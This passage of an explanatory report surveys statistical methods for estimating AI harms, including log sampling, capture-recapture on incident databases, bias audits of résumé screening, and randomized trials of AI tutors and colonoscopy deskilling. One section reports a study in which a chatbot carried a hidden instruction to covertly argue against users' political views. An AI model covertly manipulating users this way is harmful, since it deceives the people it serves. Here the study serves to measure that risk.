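| Measure of use | Growth factor | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on frontier AI (Trout and colleagues) | over 4 | down by over 60% |
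| ChatGPT weekly users (Mengesha and colleagues) | 2.8 | down 45% |
| Share of US adults who use ChatGPT (Gottfried and colleagues) | 1.3 | up 20% |

None of these is the right denominator for a database that also includes licence-plate readers and robotaxis. Even for chatbots and agents, what a unit of use involves changes over time. Trout and colleagues write that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so an hour of use in December may involve far more consequential actions than an hour in January.

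### Who else could draw the sample

Outside auditors can test chatbots without a company's permission. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers, and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. If 13 accounts are treated as independent trials, this result is compatible with alerts that work up to a fifth of the time, which would still be a poor rate.

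Tests like these measure how often a system fails when someone brings up a given subject, but not how often real teenagers bring it up. Surveys give only a rough idea of that. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12 percent of US teenagers have had emotional support from a chatbot, but that could mean once or every night. An auditor with access to a random sample of logs could measure both how often teenagers bring up the subject and how often the system fails when they do.

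Regulators could require such a sample. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits developers of the riskiest models to collecting and analysing data on models in use, but specifies no method of analysis. A regulator could supply one, with a case definition, a sample size and rules for human checking. The company would run the analysis on its own servers and return only totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. To check the company's work without anyone reading real users' messages, the regulator could use ordinary accounts to hold 500 scripted conversations that fit the case definition, then count how many the classifier flagged. If it flagged 400, its sensitivity on those scripts would be 80 percent.

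Researchers could bypass companies by asking a random sample of people to share their use of every chatbot, much as television ratings depend on households that let someone record what they watch. Such a panel would solve the double counting and cover companies that publish nothing. At 0.15 percent a week, though, a panel of 10,000 users would include only about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning, too few to detect anything but a very large change. Members might also be more guarded while someone was recording them.

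Asking people to donate old conversations avoids that last problem, because they wrote them before they knew anyone would look. But those who volunteer after a bad experience won't be typical users. It would be better to select people at random and then ask for their logs, so that researchers at least know how many refused and can compare them with those who agreed.

Insurers may eventually be able to measure how often business users make claims relative to how much they use AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool data on incidents and work with model providers to track each customer's AI use. This could work well for harms such as an agent deleting a client's files, but it would leave out private users who have no policy and make no claim.

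### The cost to privacy

When this method checks real conversations, strangers have to read some of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review, and a former reviewer who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

A statistical sample is far less intrusive than that kind of monitoring, because reviewers need to read only enough conversations to measure the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier flags 0.15 percent of a company's billion conversations, and reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged ones and 10,000 of the rest. A flagged conversation then has a one in 1,500 chance of being read, compared with one in 100,000 for an unflagged one, so the people in most distress are also the most likely to have their messages read. Removing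 names only partly protects them, since people in a crisis tend to mention their family, workplace and town.

Removing names also means that a reviewer who finds a suicide plan can't reach the person who wrote it, and some will find that hard to accept. Keeping names would allow a response, but it would make the survey a form of surveillance. OpenAI has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to leave emergencies to the live safety system, which already processes every conversation, and to keep the statistical sample anonymous, small and short-lived.

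Users should know that conversations are sampled, but telling them may change what they say. If people stop mentioning suicide to a chatbot because someone might read the conversation, the measured rate will fall while their distress stays the same, and some of them will have lost a place to talk about it. A company could test for this effect by announcing the sampling in some regions a few months before others and comparing how often users mention suicide.

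## Counting cases that nobody reports

Sampling logs can reveal only harms that leave a trace in them, and only if the company holding the logs agrees to look. Many harms don't meet both conditions. A teenager may find a fake nude image of herself and tell nobody. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked him too low for a recruiter to read his application. The teenager knows about the harm and could have ended up on a list of reported cases, so statisticians can use the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many people like her are on none of them. The applicant didn't know there was anything to report, so researchers have to find cases like his by experiment.

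### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose the police in a city have a list of 200 victims of sexual deepfakes, a charity has a list of 300, and 60 people are on both. The police know about 60 of the charity's 300 clients, or 20 percent. If they are equally likely to know about any other victim, their 200 names are 20 percent of all victims, and the total is 1,000. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists, *m* for the number of people on both and *N* for the total:

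***n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m***

The two lists contain 440 different people, so an estimated 560 victims are on neither. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to an estimate of London's population in 1661.

The variance of the estimate is roughly *n*₁*n*₂(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*)/*m*³, which gives a standard error of 97 here. Chance alone therefore leaves a range of about 810 to 1,190. The method also needs four assumptions:

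- The population is closed, meaning that no cases join or leave it between the lists. If the police list covered 2025 and the charity's covered 2026, few people would be on both and the estimate would be much too high.
- Whoever compares the lists matches them correctly. If different spellings hid 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.
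- Every victim has the same chance of being on a given list.

### When the lists are linked

Independence is usually the hardest assumption to defend. The estimate will be too low if the police refer victims to the charity, because more people will be on both lists, and too high if the two serve different neighbourhoods. Throughout the table, the true total is 1,000 and the lists have 200 and 300 names.

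| Chance that a police case is on the charity's list, compared with the average victim | People on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 | 2,000 |
| The same | 60 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 times | 90 | 667 |
| Twice | 120 | 500 |

Unequal chances of being listed have a similar effect, even if the police and the charity never communicate. Suppose half of the 1,000 victims are easy to find, with a 36 percent chance of being on the police list and a 54 percent chance of being on the charity's. For the other half, the chances are 4 and 6 percent respectively. The lists still have 200 and 300 names, but about 98 people are on both, nearly all of them easy to find, and the estimate falls to about 610. Victims with no chance of being on either list wouldn't affect the estimate.

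With three or more lists, a statistician can estimate some of the links between them, but must always make an assumption because the data never include the people on no list. Three lists produce seven observable combinations, but a model that allows every possible link has eight unknowns. Statisticians usually assume that no link involves all the lists at once. Binette and Steorts stress that this assumption can't be tested with the data.

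Estimates of the total number of cases can depend heavily on whether the lists of known cases are treated as independent. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, reanalysed four lists of people killed in Kosovo in 1999, which together name 4,400 victims. Treating the lists as independent gives an estimate of 7,400 deaths, while allowing for links between pairs of lists gives 14,300.

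### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

In 2013, British police forces, local authorities, charities and other bodies recorded 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery. Only 221 of them (8 percent) appeared on more than one list, treating the police and National Crime Agency lists as one. Silverman used the overlaps to estimate a total of 10,000 to 13,000 victims, and the government published the figure as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

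Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) attacked the estimate in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Several researchers who had produced slavery estimates replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to Binette and Steorts, the two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, the results robust and the estimates accurate. Epidemiologists had almost exactly the same argument twenty years earlier.

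Silverman's later tests support part of the criticism. Two other methods gave central estimates of 22,000 and 23,000 from a five-list version of the data. The same methods gave 12,000 and 11,400 without the list of reports from the general public, which often lack the details needed for matching. Silverman's new method gave about 12,300, close to the original figure. Estimates from Dutch data were even less stable. When Silverman merged the two smallest of six lists, the estimate from the original method rose from 60,000 to 146,000.

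The published range of 10,000 to 13,000 therefore accounts for chance error within one model, but not for uncertainty about which model to use. It is still good evidence that most victims were not on any list, because every method Silverman tried on the full data gave a total several times the recorded number.

### Counting deaths from one database

A study of migrant deaths in the Mediterranean is closer to the case of AI incidents, because it began with a single database compiled from other people's reports. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used Missing Migrants Project records of 1,562 incidents, with 25,712 deaths, between 2014 and 2025. They sorted each record's sources into four groups (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and treated each group as a list.

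The model allows for links between the lists and for deadlier incidents being easier to detect. It estimates the true totals at 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. If so, the database contains 53 to 72 percent of incidents and 62 to 81 percent of deaths. The share of deaths is higher because the project records about 75 percent of large incidents but just over 60 percent of small ones.

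Zens and Sigman acknowledge that their lists aren't truly separate, because project staff collected all the reports. If media outlets repeat official statements in ways the model doesn't capture, the totals will be too low. Staff may also have stopped noting sources once they had enough to confirm an incident. In the two-list formula, this raises the estimate of hidden incidents, although Zens and Sigman expect the opposite. If staff dropped one of the two sources for 20 of the 60 shared cases in the deepfake example, half from each list, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to about 1,380. It is therefore unclear whether the totals are too high or too low overall.

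### What the overlap of AIID and AIM could show

The same calculation is poorly suited to the AIID and AIM because both depend on news coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a media article to represent each of 9,705 entries from these databases and a third, AIAAIC. An incident that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering any of them.

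Suppose 10,000 harms occur and the press covers 1,000. If the AIID and AIM independently record 300 and 500 of those, about 150 will be in both, and the formula gives 1,000. This matches the number of harms the press covered but is only a tenth of the number that occurred. In practice, the estimate will probably be too low even for harms the press covered, because famous cases tend to enter both databases while local ones may enter neither.

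In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did much of the matching that such an estimate would need. They merged records from the three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID or AIAAIC, and 6,129 appeared only in AIM. The next table treats the AIID and AIAAIC as one list and shows the estimated total for three assumed overlaps with AIM.

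| Incidents assumed to be in both lists | Estimated incidents in the news |
|---|---|
| 500 | 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 |

The matching rules would strongly affect the result. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to compare records and told it to keep them separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a catalogue but risky for capture-recapture. If the model missed half of the true matches, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

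Such an estimate could still help analysts check the databases. If AIM's share of the estimated total rose from 30 to 50 percent in two years, they could work out how much of the rise in its count came from wider news coverage.

### Finding a less dependent list

A better second list would include cases that never reached the press. Company filings would be a very short list with many of the same gaps, even though firms listed in the United States must disclose material risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with filings. The filings mention the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem.

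The table suggests better pairs for three harms for which capture-recapture might work.

| Harm | First list | Second list | How to match cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match | News databases | Files from randomly chosen public defenders' offices | Name, date and place of arrest |
| AI-generated sexual images of children | Reports from online platforms | Reports from schools and helplines | Digital fingerprint of the image |
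| Successful AI-enabled cyberattack | Breach notices to regulators | Insurance claims | Company and date |

Some dependence would remain, because lawsuits attract journalists and a company that notifies a regulator will probably also call its insurer. Privacy is another obstacle, since a school can't simply hand over its pupils' names. Silverman describes how slavery researchers often have a trusted person match the records and give the statistician only the counts.

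A random survey makes the best second list because it selects people regardless of whether they have complained. Suppose 2,000 people have complained to a regulator about voice-cloning fraud, and a survey finds 50 victims, five of whom had complained. This implies that about 10 percent of victims complain, and that there are about 20,000 victims in total. But with only five matches, the true total could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 60,000, and a survey of a very rare harm might produce no matches.

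### Giving a range instead of a single number

When the assumptions are doubtful, it is more honest to report a range. In the deepfake example, the total is at least 440, the number of different people on the two lists. If people on the police list are at least as likely as the average victim to be on the charity's, for instance because the police refer victims to the charity, the total is at least 1,000, apart from chance error. If they are also at most twice as likely, the total is at most 2,000.

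Readers can then argue about whether the limit should be two, which is easier than arguing about a statistical model. A charity worker might know, for example, that referrals account for most of the overlap and that the limit should be four. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) generalizes this approach to many lists and calculates how far the estimate moves as the assumed dependence grows.

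Similar bounds exist for selective reporting. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying the economist Charles Manski's methods to incident databases. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 companies whether an AI agent has deleted customer files in the past year. Of the 600 that reply, 18 say yes. If none of the 400 that don't reply had such an incident, the share of companies affected is 1.8 percent, and if all of them did, it is 41.8 percent.

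That range is too wide to be very useful, but it requires no assumptions about the companies that didn't reply. If the regulator assumes that those companies are one to five times as likely to have had an incident as the companies that replied, the range narrows to 3 to 7.8 percent. Publishing both ranges would show how much of the added precision comes from judgement rather than data.

Bounds work for trends too. If the probability of recording an incident rose by 0 to 50 percent from 2024 to 2025, the AIID's 55 percent increase in recorded incidents implies that the number of harms rose by 3 to 55 percent.

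### Paired tests

None of these methods can count people who don't know they were harmed. In a paired test, researchers send the same decision-maker two applications that match except for one trait, then compare the outcomes. US housing researchers have used paired tests in national studies since 1977. Two trained testers, one white and one from a minority, visit the same estate agent, report similar incomes and requirements, and separately record what the agent offers.

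Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Minority testers could usually get an appointment and hear about at least one home. But agents told Black renters about 11 percent fewer homes than their white partners, and Black buyers about 17 percent fewer. A Black buyer who had a polite meeting and saw several houses would have had no reason to complain, since only a comparison with the white partner's visit could reveal the homes the agent had left out.

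For hiring, the two testers become two résumés. The table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's name.

| | Name B invited | Name B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Name A invited** | 300 | 110 |
| **Name A rejected** | 70 | 520 |

Employers invited 41 percent of applicants with name A and 37 percent of those with name B, a gap of four points. Of the 1,000 pairs, 820 received equal treatment and contribute nothing to the gap, so its standard error depends almost entirely on the other 180. That error is about √180/1,000, or 1.3 points, which gives a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 6.6 points. With two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants and the same invitation rates, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

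Name B alone succeeded in 70 pairs, so luck evidently plays a large part, and the 110 pairs where only A succeeded can't all be attributed to discrimination by employers. Researchers who test software can measure this luck by submitting some pairs that are identical, including the name.

### Audits of AI résumé screening

Software lets researchers run paired tests on a large scale, generating and scoring thousands of résumés in a day. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar applicants. If an employer invited everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of success by roughly one to three percentage points. A study that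 varied only gender or only race could have missed this pattern.

With a gap of two percentage points, an applicant loses one interview for every 50 applications, which nobody could detect from their own rejections. A million applicants who each applied once would lose 20,000 interviews.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He ran each pair of résumés twice, swapping the names, so that differences in qualifications cancelled out. Over 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 57 percent of the time. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt about 63 percent of the time, so order had a larger effect than gender.

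Both audits found that models tended to favour women, but their effect sizes aren't comparable. When a model must choose between two similar candidates, even a slight preference can decide the outcome, whereas when it scores candidates, a slight preference changes the outcome only for those near the threshold. Companies have since replaced many of the tested models, so an indicator would require repeating the same test on current models every year.

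Lending is harder to test from outside, because a lender checks an applicant's identity and credit history. Researchers can compare how lenders answer initial enquiries, but only a regulator or the lender could run invented credit files through the scoring model. The files should differ in more than the applicant's name, because a model that never sees race can still treat groups differently through postcodes or gaps in employment.

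### What an audit can't see

Both hiring audits tested general language models in experiments, not the products that employers use. Multiplying the gaps they found by the number of job applications in a country would assume that every employer uses such a model, gives it similar instructions, and follows its advice, but nobody has data on any of these points.

Even in the public sector, where many governments publish registers of their AI systems, it is hard to find out which systems are in use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared national registers with PSTW, a repository that covers several countries. For Norway, 48 systems appeared in both, making up 27 percent of the national register and 74 percent of PSTW's Norwegian records.

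These shares imply lists of about 179 and 65 systems. The capture-recapture formula then gives a total of about 242, of which 196 are on at least one list. For France, lists of about 120 and 80 systems with 17 matches give a total of roughly 565, of which only 183 are listed. These totals could be too low if PSTW copied some entries from the national registers, or too high if inconsistent names hid some matches. The French estimate is less reliable, but it suggests that an auditor who worked only from the registers could miss most systems.

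Employers can't assume that human review will reduce the bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. Recruiters who know the job and have more time might do better.

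### Asking sensitive questions

A survey could ask recruiters how often they reject people on the software's score without opening their applications. Many would be reluctant to admit it, just as some scam victims are too ashamed to say they were fooled. Two survey designs let people answer truthfully without revealing anything definite about themselves.

In one version of randomized response, each recruiter tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes therefore doesn't prove that a particular recruiter rejects people without reading their applications. If *p* is the true share of recruiters who do, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so the researcher can estimate *p* by doubling the share of yes answers and subtracting one. If 70 percent say yes, the estimate is 40 percent.

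With a list question, half the recruiters see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, the sensitive statement is true of about 40 percent of recruiters.

Both designs add noise. The table shows the 95 percent margin of error, in percentage points, for a survey of 1,000 recruiters. The margin for the list question is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1 in the number of true statements in each half of the sample.

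| Design | True share 40% | True share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±3.0 | ±1.4 |
| Randomized response | ±5.7 | ±6.2 |
| List question | ±12.4 | ±12.4 |

Randomized response and the list question are not much use for rare harms, because they need many more people to match the precision of a direct question. Randomized response needs 3.5 times as many when the true share is 40 percent and 21 times as many when it is 5 percent. The list question needs about 17 times as many at 40 percent and 84 times as many at 5 percent.

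Indirect questions are worth their larger margin of error when enough people would lie. If 40 percent of recruiters reject applications unread and half of them deny it, a direct question would give an estimate of 20 percent, with a small margin of error. Randomized response can also underestimate, because some people who toss heads will refuse to say yes to something they haven't done. A list question doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, so the harmless ones should rarely all apply to the same person.

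## Estimating harms that have no identifiable victims

Some harms can't be counted case by case even with complete records. Air pollution is the standard example. It contributes to common illnesses such as heart disease, and doctors almost never write it on a death certificate. Epidemiologists therefore estimate the total number of deaths without identifying the victims. They measure how much pollution people breathe, use long-running studies to estimate how much the risk of death rises with exposure, and calculate how many deaths would not have occurred in cleaner air. Researchers could estimate some effects of AI in the same way, including small shifts in political opinion and a gradual loss of professional skill.

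### The attributable fraction

The calculation needs two numbers. One is *p*, the share of the population with the exposure. The other is the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If the unexposed have a risk of 1, the average risk in the whole population is 1 + *p*(RR − 1), and *p*(RR − 1) is the part due to the exposure. The attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without it:

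**attributable fraction = *p*(RR − 1) / [1 + *p*(RR − 1)]**

Suppose 10 percent of adults use chatbots heavily, and heavy use raises the risk of depression by a fifth, a relative risk of 1.2. The attributable fraction is 0.02/1.02, or about 2 percent. In a country with 500,000 episodes of depression a year, heavy use would cause about 9,800 of them. Heavy users would have about 59,000 episodes in total. Five in six of these would have happened anyway, and doctors could not tell which ones.

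| Share exposed | RR = 1.05 | RR = 1.2 | RR = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 16.0% | 48.7% |

A weak effect on almost everyone can do more harm than a strong effect on a few. An exposure that raises risk by a fifth in 95 percent of people causes 16 percent of cases, while one that doubles the risk in 10 percent of people causes 9 percent.

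The formula assumes that the exposure causes the whole difference in risk. If lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots heavily and to become depressed, part of the relative risk of 1.2 reflects loneliness. The attributable fraction would be 1 percent if the true causal relative risk were 1.1, and zero if loneliness explained all of the increased risk. The formula is only approximate when researchers have adjusted the relative risk for such differences, and multiplying the share of cases who had the exposure by (RR − 1)/RR is then more accurate.

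The fractions of cases attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100 percent. If an episode of depression required both heavy chatbot use and the loss of a job, removing either would have prevented it, so the episode counts towards both fractions.

Surveys and company logs can supply *p*. The causal effect is usually much harder to find.

### Effects from randomized trials

Comparing users with non-users is often misleading because people choose whether to use AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 American pupils who had access to a maths website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But motivated pupils may both practise more and do better in tests, even without the website. Random assignment removes this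 problem because the groups then differ only by chance.

A randomized trial suits political persuasion, since a voter whose opinion has moved slightly can't know that a chatbot moved it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes one such trial. The researchers built their own chatbot, gave registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and about 510 took part.

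| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One reason for the small covert effect is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for low exposure doubled the effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations, so exposure is only part of the explanation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

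An estimate for a whole population multiplies the average effect per person by the number of people reached. Suppose a company gave the hidden instruction to a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users. A one-point shift would change the views of 500,000 people. If 1 percent of those users had an open conversation instead, a 21-point shift would change the views of 105,000. The covert method could do more in total, though it is far weaker per person. But its confidence interval runs from 800,000 people moving the opposite way to 1.85 million moving the intended way. The calculation also assumes that pushing everyone in one direction would work as well as arguing against each person's own view, which is doubtful because many users would already agree.

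A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point shift would need about 37,000 respondents, more than 14 times as many as answered the final survey. The results also cover only one issue, which the researchers chose because few people have firm views on it. Participants were paid to use the chatbot and knew they might see persuasive content. On the other hand, a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

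Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted. In their pilot experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks.

Even a randomized trial can produce a number that is hard to use. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, received an AI tutor that answered students' questions using course materials. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses,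 the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40 percent of those used it in only one session. If use of the tutor caused the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, users must have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15), enough to put an average student in the bottom 1 percent. That isn't credible, so either access affected students who never used the tutor, perhaps because their instructors taught differently, or much of the difference is chance.

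Chance is a serious possibility because the researchers randomized instructors, not students. If a tenth of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors, 2,379 students in 30 groups provide about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) quotes the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study". The university has held off on a wider release, which seems right. For the same reason, nobody should multiply 0.37 by the number of students with AI tutors.

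The effect may also depend on how the tutor works. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of answering directly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better learning with tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, some of which withheld final answers. An estimate for the whole population would require data on how many students use each kind of tutor.

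### Rollouts and withheld access

When an organisation can't introduce AI everywhere at once, it can choose at random who gets it first. Suppose 20 hospital departments get an AI system this year and another 20 get it next year. Doctors in both groups take the same annual test without AI. The early group's average falls from 80 to 77, while the waiting group's rises from 80 to 81. The estimated effect is −4 points, because the early group would probably have gained a point too. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Choosing the order at random makes that plausible, and researchers can check it by comparing the groups on several tests before the rollout.

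The comparison becomes unreliable once the late group also gets AI. Suppose AI lowers a department's scores by two points in its first year of use and by three more in its second. In the second year of the rollout, the late group's scores fall by two points and the early group's by three. An analyst who used the early group as the comparison would conclude that AI had raised scores by a point. Some common regression methods include such comparisons automatically, so analysts should compare new adopters only with departments that don't have AI yet.

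AI companies could provide similar evidence by releasing a new feature, such as long-term memory, to randomly chosen accounts a few months early. Researchers could then survey users with and without the feature and compare their wellbeing. The company would only have to record which accounts got the feature and when.

Researchers can also withhold access to an AI tool from a comparison group. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly gave 334 students preparing for an exam either a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after reading independently, or a textbook with unrestricted use of the tutor. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. Random assignment isolates the tutor's effect, but the study covers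 one exam and can't show whether years of AI tutoring would leave students less able to study alone.

Withholding AI is harder when people already have it on their phones. Researchers can pay a random group to stop using it for a month, but that measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Someone who has relied on AI for three years may do badly in the first month without it and recover later. A milder option is to encourage a random group to use AI more, or less, and compare their outcomes with those of a control group. But if the encouragement changes use among only 10 percent of the group, the effect on the group average will be a tenth of the effect on those people, which makes it hard to detect.

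### The excess over a forecast

Some changes reach everyone at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Epidemics pose this problem too. Many victims die without being tested, and others die because hospitals are full. Statisticians use earlier years, the season and the age of the population to estimate how many deaths would normally have occurred, then subtract that from the actual number. For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide, nearly three times the 5.4 million deaths that countries had reported as COVID-19.

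The same method could detect a loss of skill in a profession that tests its members without AI. Suppose average scores were 80, 81, 82 and 83 in the four years before AI arrived and 81 in the year after. If analysts forecast that the earlier trend would continue, the expected score is 84 and the shortfall is three points. If they instead use the four-year average of 81.5 as the forecast, the shortfall is only half a point. Most of the three-point estimate therefore depends on the choice of forecast, so analysts should choose the forecasting method before they see the new scores.

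The excess also includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as a new syllabus or a different mix of candidates. A comparison with a skill that AI doesn't affect can help. If doctors' scores for stitching wounds fell as much as their scores for reading scans, AI would be an unlikely cause. Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they extend, so the method suits a sudden change better than one that takes a decade.

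### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Colonoscopy offers unusually good data on this question. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. If doctors come to rely on it and miss more adenomas when it is off, neither they nor their patients will know.

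*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unassisted examinations from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. Once the software was in place, the date determined whether it was switched on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At that rate, doctors would find an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted examinations.

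With AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. AI seemed to add about three points compared with unassisted examinations in the same months, but the rate was still three points lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. If the drop in unassisted performance is real, trials that compare assisted with unassisted examinations by the same doctors may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because AI has already affected how those doctors perform without it.

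The drop could have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The mix of patients also changed, and adjusting for age and sex may not have fully corrected for this. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if chance had raised their rates in the first period.

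The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors this experienced would hardly have changed in a few months for reasons other than AI. But their experience also makes it surprising that AI could erode their skills so quickly, so a temporary loss of attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of ability.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after AI is removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

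| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days, in which case both results could be correct.

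The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge. Their last period came about 17 months after their first on average, and trainees normally improve in that time. Without a similar group who never used AI, we can't tell whether they improved less than they would have otherwise. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the failure to develop a skill never-skilling, as opposed to deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has. By contrast, a Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better on their own. But it followed only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

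### A regular indicator of skill loss

These studies suggest how a health service could track the problem. The design below is a proposal.

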